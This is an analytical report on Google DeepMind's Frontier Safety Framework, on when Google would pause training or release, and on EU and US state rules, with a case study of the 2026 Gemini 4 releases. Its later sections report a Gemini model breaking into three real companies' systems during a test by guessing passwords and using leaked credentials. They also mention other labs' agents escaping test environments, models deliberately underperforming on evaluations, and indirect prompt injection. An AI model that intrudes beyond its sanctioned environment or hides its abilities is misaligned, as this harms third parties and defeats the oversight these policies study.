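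This is reasonable for one release, but it can go wrong when several companies reason the same way. Once one company has released a model with weak safeguards, a second can correctly argue that its own weak safeguards add little risk, and so can a third. Attackers can then get help from any of the three models, and no company can prevent this by improving only its own safeguards, which gives each a further argument for not improving them.

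The comparison can also go out of date. If the first company fixes its model, Google's becomes the easier one to misuse, even though it has not changed. Google writes that it may update a safety case based on monitoring after release, but it does not list a competitor's improvement as a reason to do so.

For models that speed up AI research, where the danger may come from the model itself, Google leaves competitors out of M and considers the model's own tendencies instead. Competitors still count towards E.

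In version 3.0, Google also removed the caveat that made its adoption of the protocols depend on other organisations, so it no longer reserves the right to set the whole framework aside because others do less. Competitors now matter in narrower ways, mainly through M and E, though a single weakly protected model elsewhere could still change either judgement.

### "If" and "only after"

Under the criteria, Google will deem a risk acceptable *if* certain conditions hold. Meeting the conditions is therefore enough for acceptance, but the wording does not rule out accepting a risk when they are not met. In version 3.0, Google wrote "if, for example", which explicitly leaves room for grounds for acceptance that it did not list.

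People often mean more than this in ordinary speech. A parent who tells a child "you can go out if you tidy your room" also means that the child can't go out otherwise. Readers can fairly take Google's list the same way, especially in version 3.1, where Google removed "for example".

Even on that stricter reading, the rule for development is incomplete. It says that failing the criteria makes the risk unacceptable, but not that an unacceptable risk halts training. Meta's policy, as METR quotes it, says that if nothing stands between a model and a catastrophic outcome, Meta will "not further develop the model" until it has identified adequate mitigations. Most people would assume that a company stops doing something once it has judged the risk unacceptable, and Google may well intend that, but its framework has no equivalent sentence.

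The timing of Google's assessments further weakens this implied hold. The only assessment of a new frontier model that Google schedules at a fixed point comes before external deployment, when most of the training that a hold might have prevented is over. Google also evaluates models after training runs and may assess them more often, but it does not tie the development criterion to any stage of training.

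Google uses much stronger wording for release. In version 3.0, external deployments of a model that has reached a critical level "take place only after" the appropriate governance function has found the safety case adequate. Under that wording, if reviewers never approve the safety case, Google never releases the model. This is a hold, though Google doesn't call it one, because it applies by default and ends when a stated condition is met.

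In September 2025, Google began requiring a review before every external deployment, not just before general availability, so even a release to a few selected security companies needed one. It also required a review before "large scale internal deployments" of models that speed up AI research. The same version therefore made the hold on release firmer while making the hold on development implicit.

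The review covers only deployment mitigations, and Google deals with security separately. Reviewers may consider how likely someone is to circumvent or deactivate the safeguards, which a thief with a copy of the weights could do. They could therefore refuse to approve a model because of weak security, but the rule does not require them to.

The standard they apply is also close to circular. In version 3.0, one consideration in deciding whether the risk is at an appropriate level is "whether the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level by mitigations". Google simplified the wording in version 3.1, but a model's remaining risk is still acceptable if mitigations have brought it to an acceptable level. Google acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis" and says it aims to balance safety with innovation.

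Google concluded in version 3.0 that its process could "reliably prevent models posing unacceptable levels of risk from being deployed". It made no similar claim about development. In version 3.1, it kept the claim about deployment but took out "reliably".

### What changed in version 3.1

Google announced version 3.1 in a short addition to its September post. Some changes made the framework stricter, and others gave Google more discretion.

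The most important tightening is that Google DeepMind now also reviews less dangerous models before release, including those that have reached only a tracked capability level. Under version 3.0, a model that could help somebody carry out a chemical attack causing significant but not severe harm would have passed automatically. No tracked level covers cyberattacks, so a model that has reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level still passes without a review.

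The other tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness. Google took its definition almost word for word from "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1", which had no acceptance criteria in version 3.0, and has now added some. External deployment and high-risk internal use are acceptable if Google judges its security adequate and either its mitigations are good enough or the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. For further development, adequate security is enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this possibly the most important tracked level to get right, and criticises Google for leaving it unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

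Google dropped "Instrumental Reasoning Level 2", which had been the clearest case for a hold in version 2.0. Under version 3.1, a model could still fail the review for release or high-risk internal use if a monitor can no longer catch its dangerous reasoning. But the review does not cover training, and METR points out that developers can detect and address some risks, including deceptive alignment, only during training.

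The scope of the internal review also changed, from "large scale" to "high-risk" use. High-risk uses are those that could enable severe threats, and Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. The review would now cover ten engineers using a model to automate research, which might not have counted as a large-scale deployment. But Google could skip the review if it gave every employee a model for drafting emails. For misuse risks, Google states that condition M does not apply to internal use.

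Google raised its recommended security for the misuse critical levels from level 2 to level 2+. The protection it had reported for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think would now fall short of the recommendation for a model at the weapons critical level, so Google would have to improve it or rely on E. But Google also made E slightly easier to meet by adding "mitigations already in place" to the grounds on which it may find its security adequate. The higher recommendation does little to raise the minimum while Google can still rely on E.

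Google also changed the purpose of response plans. A new glossary defines them as plans that Google makes "to prepare for future models reaching a CCL". In 2024 and early 2025, the plans also covered the flagged model, and the hold would have applied to that model. A hold on the current model fits poorly with a plan for later ones. The definition also refers to "a new alert threshold", which suggests that Google need not write another plan when a model reaches a threshold that an earlier model has already passed.

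If the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may now include "updating the alert threshold". Version 3.0 had suggested additional tests in such cases. Since the model has already passed the threshold, updating it would usually mean raising it. Suppose Google sets an alert at 6 out of 20 hard tasks, a model solves 7, and experts think the critical level is about 18. Moving the alert to 12 would stop it from going off for every new model. But if the next model solved 19, Google would get no warning before the critical level. The glossary places alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, which is hard to reconcile with the wide buffer that Google planned in 2024.

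Google may skip the capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers. It may do this only if the governance function finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical or tracked level.

In version 3.0, Google no longer named the three councils listed in version 2.0 or stated that governance bodies would approve response plans. In version 3.1, it added a three-sentence governance section that describes the company's internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" but does not name any part of it. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

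### One model under all four versions

An invented case illustrates the combined effect of these changes. A Gemini model has tripled the rate of progress in Google's AI research. Google protects the model's weights at RAND's security level 2 and is six months from reaching level 3. Among other things, it still lacks controls that would stop an employee acting alone from gaining access to the weights. Its deployment mitigations are good, and reviewers would approve a safety case for them.

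A threefold speed-up is enough to reach the research level in every version. Google gave threefold as its example in version 1.0 and twofold in version 2.0, and has given no figure since. The case is still hypothetical, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

| Version | Security standard | Further training | External release | Use by Google's researchers |
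|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | An "appropriate" level, not specified | Google should have stopped before the model got this far, if it considered level 3 appropriate | Needs appropriate deployment mitigations | No settled rule |
| 2.0 | Level 3, recommended to the whole field | The response plan "may involve" a hold | General availability only after a safety case review | No review needed |
| 3.0 | Level 3, or security otherwise judged adequate | Acceptable if Google judges level 2 adequate; if not, no instruction | Only after a safety case review | Large-scale use only after a safety case review |
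| 3.1 | Level 3, or security otherwise judged adequate | Acceptable if Google judges level 2 adequate; if not, no instruction | Only after a review of the remaining risk, including a safety case | High-risk use only after the same review |

Version 1.0 is potentially the strictest on training. On Google DeepMind's 2024 scale, level 2 would have been enough only if Google had thought this capability needed no more than ordinary industry practice.

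Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, whether Google can keep training depends partly on who else has such a model. If a competitor has one and also protects it at level 2, Google can judge its own security adequate and keep training for the six months. If no competitor has one, Google has no similar model to compare with and needs another reason. It may already have one, because both versions expect the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", which would make stolen weights less useful. Google uses this argument to explain why it does not recommend more than level 3, but it could also use it to justify staying at level 2. If Google rejected this argument and every other, the criterion would not be met, and the reader would have to infer that training stops.

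In the later versions, the review may come too late, although the last column looks much stricter. In version 1.0, a model reached the research level if it "could" significantly accelerate AI research when widely deployed. Version 2.0 required that the model "can or has been used" to do so. Since version 3.0, a model reaches the level only if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up as a result. The review of heavy use would therefore be triggered only after Google's researchers had already used the model heavily.

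Google could avoid this problem by acting at the alert threshold, and it may draw on its own records of the pace of its research. Under version 3.1, a review might also come earlier if the model had reached the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. But a newly trained model that could triple the pace of research would not have reached the research level if nobody had yet used it for research. It would have reached that level under the 2024 definition, and Google would have had to consider whether its security was ready before its researchers started using the model.

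## 2025 and 2026: laws and codes that bear on a hold at Google

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the framework do not require Google to stop training a model, even if it judges the model's risks unacceptable. The European Union's code of practice comes close to imposing that requirement, and California's law makes Google keep whatever promises it has already published.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet those duties, and Google signed it that year. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that matters for holds. The independent experts who led the drafting expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a model within its scope.

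Signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". It must also add mitigations and then repeat the risk assessment before it proceeds.

This requirement is firmer than anything Google's own framework says about development. It resembles what Google promised in Seoul in 2024, but it is backed by a regulator. In the invented example used earlier, a model triples the pace of Google's AI research while its weights are protected at level 2 instead of the recommended level 3. If Google found that security inadequate, a reader of version 3.1 could only infer that training would stop. Under the code, Google could not proceed until it had improved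 the security and reassessed the risk.

Google would still decide what counts as acceptable, because each signatory writes its own criteria. But under the code, those criteria should normally be based on measurable levels of capability, and the company must add a safety margin for errors such as tests that understate what a model can do. Google's critical capability levels depend on phrases like "at severe scale", so it is debatable how measurable they are.

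The code is also stricter than Google's framework about relying on competitors' security. Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google may judge its security adequate because it matches the protection of similar models elsewhere. The code exempts a model from its security commitment only if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, so a competitor's poorly secured private model would not justify an exemption.

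The duty to stop is less certain for training than for release. The code's list of steps includes keeping a model off the market but not pausing a training run. A company must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but during training it may rely on lighter tests at points it chooses. However, signatories accept that every commitment should be read in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which favours the stricter reading.

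Before a model goes on sale, the company must also send the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision to proceed. The report must explain how the company made the decision and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate the justification. Outsiders lacked much of this information when Gemini models reached alert thresholds in 2025, but the AI Office must keep confidential information private.

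The underlying duties took effect on 2 August 2025, the day after Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, through measures such as requests for information, access to models and recalls. Google released Gemini 3 Pro while the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. It released the Gemini 4 models in autumn 2026, after the Commission's powers had begun. A recall takes a model off the market but does not stop a training run.

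### A likely source for the acceptance criteria

The code may help explain why Google reorganised its framework around risk acceptance. Version 3.0, with its new acceptance criteria, appeared about ten weeks after the code. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind promises an early review if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". The code uses almost the same words. Google has not said that it made the changes because of the code, but the similar wording is unlikely to be a coincidence.

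The code covers how a company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and then specifies what follows if it is not. If Google did borrow from the code, it left out part of the second step. Its framework describes how Google will decide whether a risk is acceptable for both development and deployment, but gives a firm consequence only for deployment. Google may have assumed that the code supplied the consequence for development, but a reader of the framework would not know that, and a company can leave a voluntary code.

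The code also requires a changelog explaining how and why a signatory updated its framework. The published version 3.0 has no changelog, so it does not explain why the hold sentence is missing. Google may have given the AI Office a fuller account, since signatories must send the office an unredacted copy of their framework.

### California enforces what a company has written

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

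The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of unreleased weights and internal use. Holds are not among them, so a company could comply without mentioning holds in its framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this regulatory approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

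A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. That maximum is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for Google. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A public finding that Google broke its own safety rules might well cost it more than the fine.

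Because the law enforces what a company has written, the company's obligations depend heavily on the verb it used. The first row of this table is hypothetical because Google replaced version 2.0 before the law took effect.

| Wording in the framework | What would break it |
|---|---|
| A response plan "may involve" a hold (version 2.0) | Nothing, whether or not Google stopped |
| External deployments "take place only after" a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable (version 3.1) | A release without that finding |
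| The same rule for high-risk internal deployments of models at the AI research and misalignment levels (version 3.1) | Starting such use without that finding |
| Google "will assess" a model that reaches an alert threshold (version 3.1) | Skipping the assessment |
| Risk "will be deemed" acceptable for further development "if" security is adequate (version 3.1) | Perhaps accepting the risk after finding security inadequate, but not simply continuing to train |

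The Attorney General could check whether a company followed an "only after" rule by comparing the approval date with the release date. It would be much harder to show that reviewers had approved a model on weak evidence. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, which might cover a sham review, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

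SB 53's definitions may also leave out part of Google's framework. The law defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, and it counts a cyberattack as such a risk only when a model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Google's cyber critical capability level largely concerns models that help human attackers. If Google released a model at that level without a review, it could argue that the law did not cover the rule it broke.

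The Attorney General can't see when a company skips a review. SB 53 deals with this partly by protecting whistleblowers. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, which includes breaking its own framework. They may also report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. An employee who thought Google should have put a model on hold could therefore report the danger, but would have a stronger case if Google had released the model without reviewing it.

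A law like this gives companies a reason to promise less. If Google wrote that it "will stop training" under certain conditions, it would be exposed to penalties that its current wording avoids. But SB 53 probably does not explain why Google removed the old hold sentence. Google published version 3.0 a week before the governor approved the bill, and the old sentence carried almost no legal risk because it used the word "may".

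The law also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Google had deleted the hold sentence in January 2026 instead of September 2025, it would have had to justify the deletion or argue that it was not material.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five companies, including Google DeepMind, had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It judged that the frameworks still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. This is roughly what one would expect from rules that require a company to have a framework but mostly let the company decide how strict it is.

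### Google appears to have one framework for all of this

Anthropic published a separate compliance document for the California law in December 2025, according to its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the review by a GovAI team member, reports that OpenAI has also published one for its regulatory obligations. The reviewer found no sign that Google had done the same and tentatively welcomed this, since a separate compliance document seemed unnecessary.

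As of July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page listed the four versions of the framework and the safety reports on its models, but no document for California's SB 53. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model under the Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.1 of the framework cites Anthropic's California document in a footnote, but Google does not describe its framework as a response to the law.

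Version 3.1 is therefore almost certainly the text that California would enforce. Google does not seem to have separately stated for SB 53 when it would stop, so the Attorney General would have to rely on the framework's rule on release and its incomplete rule on development.

Google's use of a single document benefits outsiders because it gives the company less room to keep its stricter promises out of the text that a state can enforce. A company with a voluntary policy and a separate compliance framework can put those promises only in the policy.

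### New York and Illinois

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor Illinois's SB 315 bans companies from deploying a model at a given level of risk. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In 2026 the state repealed that text and replaced much of it with California's approach (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires transparency and reporting. It also lets a new state office make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so its requirements could become more specific. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three states' laws very similar except for the Illinois law's audits.

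From 1 January 2028, large developers covered by the Illinois law must pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, found no comparable requirement in California or New York. The maximum penalty under the Illinois law is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor could ask Google for the record of each review and check that it came before the release. The auditor could check little about holds on training, because Google has not written down when it must hold training. The law also has rules on publishing audit results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so the public may learn whether Google followed its rule on release.

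### Training and internal use

These laws are strongest at release. In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Google published its detailed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 days after release. A delay like that would probably break the law today if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the law's threshold for a frontier model. Calling the model "experimental" would be unlikely to help, because the law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and a free release to hundreds of millions of people fits that description poorly.

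Internal use gets less scrutiny. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Developers must also describe how they review their mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Google's rule in version 3.0 covered large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research, which is close to the law's wording. Version 3.1 covers high-risk use instead, so it is unclear what review Google would give extensive internal use that it considers low-risk.

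The largest gap in these laws and codes concerns training. California requires companies to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not set a level of security below which they must stop training. Singer and colleagues list AI that fully automates AI research among the challenges the state has not yet responded to. Only the European code expressly makes further development depend on an acceptable level of risk, and Google sets the criteria for what is acceptable.

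### What Google has promised to tell governments

A government that cannot stop a dangerous model's training might still be able to act if it learned of the model in time, but under California's incident-reporting rules it would often learn too late. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the incidents covered involve harm that has already happened. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so Google would not have to report a theft as a critical safety incident while the thieves were still working out how to use the model.

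Governments could get an earlier warning through Google DeepMind's promise to inform them, which it kept from version 2.0. The promise still applies only if Google assesses that a model at a critical capability level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Even then, Google says in version 3.1 only that it will "aim to share relevant information", and only where this "will facilitate safety of frontier AI". The information "may include" details of the model, test results and mitigation plans, "where appropriate" and subject to confidentiality, security and the protection of proprietary information.

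Google could use each qualification as a reason to stay silent. For example, Google could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for weapons, which is different from assessing that it had.

The promise is just as uncertain in the situation where a hold matters most. Suppose Google finishes training a model that has reached the cyber critical level, and the safeguards it needs will take another three months. Google keeps the model from the public but continues to train it. Assuming nobody steals the weights, Google could reasonably conclude that a model nobody outside the company can use does not yet pose a material risk to public safety, and so tell no government about it.

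## September to December 2026: Gemini 4 and two critical levels Google could not rule out

On 30 September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model so far. Google said it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It gave the model first to organisations that defend computer networks. Thirteen days later, it opened Argon to the public and disclosed that it could not rule out that the model had reached two critical capability levels, one for biological weapons and one for cyberattacks.

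### Thirteen days of restricted access

The first outside users belonged to Google's Fairwind programme, which gives vetted defenders early access to its models. Google had opened the programme on 3 September with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Riley (2026) reports in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that more than 650 organisations had joined by the end of the month, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

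Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach". Google was still strengthening its safeguards against the use of Argon for cyberattacks or weapons development, and was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Kavukcuoglu (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was "rolling out soon". On 13 October, he announced in a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that it was available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

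| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Google opens the Fairwind programme |
| 18 September | Google confirms that Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests in May |
| 28 September | President Trump convenes AI executives to sign a safety agreement |
| 30 September | Google announces Argon and gives it to Fairwind members |
| 13 October | Google opens Argon to the public and reports its findings on the critical levels |
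| 28 October | Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon, again for Fairwind members first |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |

### Why Google could not rule out the two levels

In Google's cyber tests, Argon completed all 12 simulated end-to-end attacks, in which a model must carry out every stage by itself. The previous generation had completed five. A year earlier, Google had judged Gemini 3 Pro below the cyber critical level partly because it completed none of 13 challenges of this type.

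While a model fails most of a hard test, Google can reasonably say that it is still short of the critical level. Once the model passes everything, Google can no longer make that argument, because the test can't show how much further the model's abilities extend. Google then needs a harder test or a different kind of evidence. Google accepted that Argon might have reached the critical level.

However, the score does not prove that Argon reached the level, because a simulated attack measures only the model's contribution. A model reaches the level by adding expected harm "at severe scale", and that harm also depends on who the attackers are, how well their targets defend themselves and what help the attackers could get elsewhere.

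Google also reported gains in biology, based on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model and assess what they obtain. This evidence is more subjective than a count of completed attacks, because somebody has to judge how useful an answer would be to a real attacker. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons level, but decided months later that the model was below it. Argon's biological result could be revised in the same way, but the cyber result looks harder to reverse.

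Google judged the risk acceptable in both areas and used safety cases to support that judgement. As it had with Deep Think, Google took the precaution of preparing a safety case for a level the model might have reached.

A safety case of this kind depends on how well the safeguards work, and Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon covers tests of two aspects of them. Coverage tests check whether the safeguards respond to the full range of dangerous requests. A filter that catches questions about disabling a power grid but misses questions about hospital networks has poor coverage. Robustness tests check whether the safeguards still work when someone tries to trick the model, and Google also assessed how severe a successful trick would be. A company needs good results on both because an attacker will look for the weakness that is easier to exploit.

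Google also examined whether Argon could recognise a biological or chemical evaluation and deliberately do badly on it. This matters for every alert threshold, because a model that hid its abilities during tests could reach a critical level without setting off an alert, and nobody would consider a hold. Independent testers contributed to the assessments of all three misuse risks: weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

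On the risk of losing control of the model, Google found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated but that humans remained involved.

Google disclosed much more about Argon than it had about Gemini 2.5 Pro, its first flagged model. The safety report runs to more than 90 pages, compared with eight pages on severe risks in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. Google also published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) on the day it opened the model to the public, whereas readers had waited 34 days for the detailed results on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone who thought the findings called for a hold could have said so that day, but Fairwind members had already been able to use the model for almost two weeks.

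### Whether the restriction was a hold

The 13 days fit fairly well as a hold on public release. Google had a working model but unfinished safeguards, and it did not release the model to the public until it judged the risk acceptable. Readers of version 1.0 would have expected something like this when a model was ready before its mitigations were.

The restriction on Argon fits the definition less well if a hold has to last until a stated condition is met. "Rolling out soon" is a forecast. The closest Google came to a condition was saying that it was "still hardening" the safeguards, but it did not say how strong they had to be. If Google had announced that Argon would stay restricted until, for instance, testers needed more than a certain number of hours to get around its protections, outsiders could have checked the release against that condition.

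Version 3.1's rule on external deployment covers releases to Fairwind members as well as to the public. If the rule applied to Argon, Google needed that finding by 30 September, not 13 October.

Google could have met the rule if a governance body found in September that the risk was acceptable for vetted defenders, and in October that it was acceptable for everyone. This would have been sensible, because the framework allows Google to fit its safeguards to each use, and a network defender is a much safer user than an anonymous member of the public. But the published dates show only when Google disclosed its conclusions, not when anyone approved the first release or whether Google already suspected that Argon had reached the two levels.

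Version 3.1's exception for low-risk external deployments would not have helped much here, because it still requires a finding of acceptable risk, and 650 organisations is well above a small number of trusted testers.

The September decision matters more because of the version of Argon these organisations received. According to Riley, Fairwind members and Google's internal teams got a model with the cyber guardrails removed. Defenders have a good reason to want this, because they may have to write a working attack to find out whether a flaw in their software is serious, and a model that refuses to help with attacks can't do that for them. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google reported Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide.

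For these users, Google had to rely heavily on choosing the right organisations. It also ran separate monitors that followed Argon's reasoning and actions and could stop the model if it went beyond what a user intended. These monitors are less useful against a user with malicious instructions, because the model would then be doing what the user intended.

Each additional organisation with access raises the chance that an attacker will be able to use the access of at least one. Suppose each of 650 members has a one-in-a-thousand chance, an invented figure, of letting this happen. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999⁶⁵⁰, or about 48%. Google could lower this probability by limiting what each member can do and watching for odd behaviour, so the real figure may be far smaller. A governance body would still need evidence that vetted access works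 as a safeguard.

Google may have planned the 13 days as an ordinary stage of the launch. It had set up Fairwind four weeks before announcing Argon and used the programme again for Carbon, which suggests that restricted access had become its normal way of introducing its strongest models, whatever the tests found. A standing practice is easier to start than an emergency hold because nobody has to win an argument inside the company first. Restricted access also gives defenders a chance to repair their software before attackers get the same tool, but 13 days is a short time for this, especially for a hospital that has to wait for somebody else to write the repair before installing it.

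The episode can't show how Google would have behaved if the safeguards had still been inadequate on 13 October. The company finished them, or judged that it had, within two weeks. The case would have been harder if the safeguards had taken months while customers waited and competitors released similar models. Competition was close at the time. On a test of long software engineering tasks, Argon scored 77.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released the week before, scored 74.2%, according to Google's chart.

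### The White House agreement

Argon's restricted release came two days after President Trump convened the heads of the AI industry to sign a joint safety agreement. Ginzburg (2026) noted the timing in *Google unveils a new AI model, but is in no hurry to release it to the public*, a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet. Another ynet headline described Trump as letting AI companies supervise themselves, with "no laws and no fines".

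The timing is weak evidence that the restriction resulted from the agreement. Google had opened the Fairwind programme almost four weeks before the signing, and a company would be unlikely to plan a staged launch for more than 650 organisations in two days. Google attributed the restriction to its unfinished safeguards and the voluntary process for access before release. That process may have contributed to the wait, since officials need time with a model to learn anything from it. But because it is voluntary, Google could presumably have gone ahead without it.

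For a hold, whether an agreement is voluntary or enforceable matters most when the company wants to continue. An agreement without fines might make it embarrassing for Google to release a model against the government's advice, but it would not stop the release. The decision would still depend largely on Google's own judgement of the risk, as it does under the framework.

### No sign that development paused

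No evidence has emerged that Google stopped training its models or using them internally because of Argon's results. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the company announced it, although the public release was held back. Some were using it to translate large programs, including the core of an operating system with more than 800,000 lines of code, into Rust, a language that prevents many common security flaws. Others had it search for wasted memory in Google's data centres.

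This is consistent with version 3.1. Even if Google had been certain that Argon was at the critical level, it could have continued training before finishing the safeguards against cyberattacks, as long as it judged the weights secure enough.

Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, 15 days after opening Argon to the public. Google said Carbon showed "the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward", according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026). Neon followed three weeks later. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counted Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks.

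Google probably restricted access to a model for a short time while development continued. A company that had stopped development over a dangerous capability would be unlikely to present its pace as an achievement in the same month. Release dates are an imperfect guide to training, however. Google may have finished most of Carbon's training before it knew Argon's final results, and it could have paused some other project for a few days without telling anyone.

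Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in September after their agents broke into outside systems or escaped from test environments. Google reported an incident of its own that month.

### The break-ins during testing in May

On 18 September Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Irregular, an outside company, ran the test, which required Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company's software.

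Two mistakes made the break-ins possible, as Sabin (2026) described in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. The fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In the other two it found login details in public code repositories and used them.

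Google said that the model stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google also said that the break-ins did no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had made sure the three companies knew about the break-ins and had worked with Irregular on changes to its tests.

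After similar incidents involving Claude models, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Google's milder judgement has some basis if Gemini stopped as soon as it understood where it was. But outsiders have only Google's account of when the model understood this, and Google has not said which Gemini model was involved.

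Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July, but Google did not make them public until the newspaper story about seven weeks later. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) complained that Google had "kept it quiet for months" and that neither Google nor the other AI companies with similar incidents had publicly apologised. Adkins replied in general terms that safe development is critical and that Google invests deeply in it.

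None of these three articles mentions a response plan, or a hold on testing or training, and the framework did not clearly call for either. Google draws up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold in an evaluation. Guessing passwords is a basic technique, so a model's use of it is little evidence about whether the model could help to disable a power grid. An accidental break-in is evidence about whether Google and its contractors can keep a capable model inside a test, but the framework has no threshold for that. Google could still have stopped similar tests after the incident until it had checked them, and may have done so, but it reported only that the testing procedures had changed.

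### Carbon and Neon

Carbon raised the same questions as Argon, but there was less published evidence to answer them. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called it Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that it clearly beat the previous record on a test of finding vulnerabilities in complex software. Google also said that Carbon was better than Argon at repairing the flaws it found. Since Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the cyber critical level, it would need a strong argument to rule this out for Carbon.

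Google did report better behaviour. Several internal teams that used Carbon for live programming work saw nearly 80% fewer misalignment alerts. The model tried to cheat on only 0.4% of the problems in one programming test and never succeeded. It blocked every attack in a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page.

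These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern a different danger from the one that made Google restrict Argon. A model that does what its user wants and ignores instructions planted by strangers is safer for an honest user, but that reliability also helps a dishonest one. To judge whether Carbon's cyber risk was acceptable, outsiders would need coverage and robustness results like those Google published for Argon.

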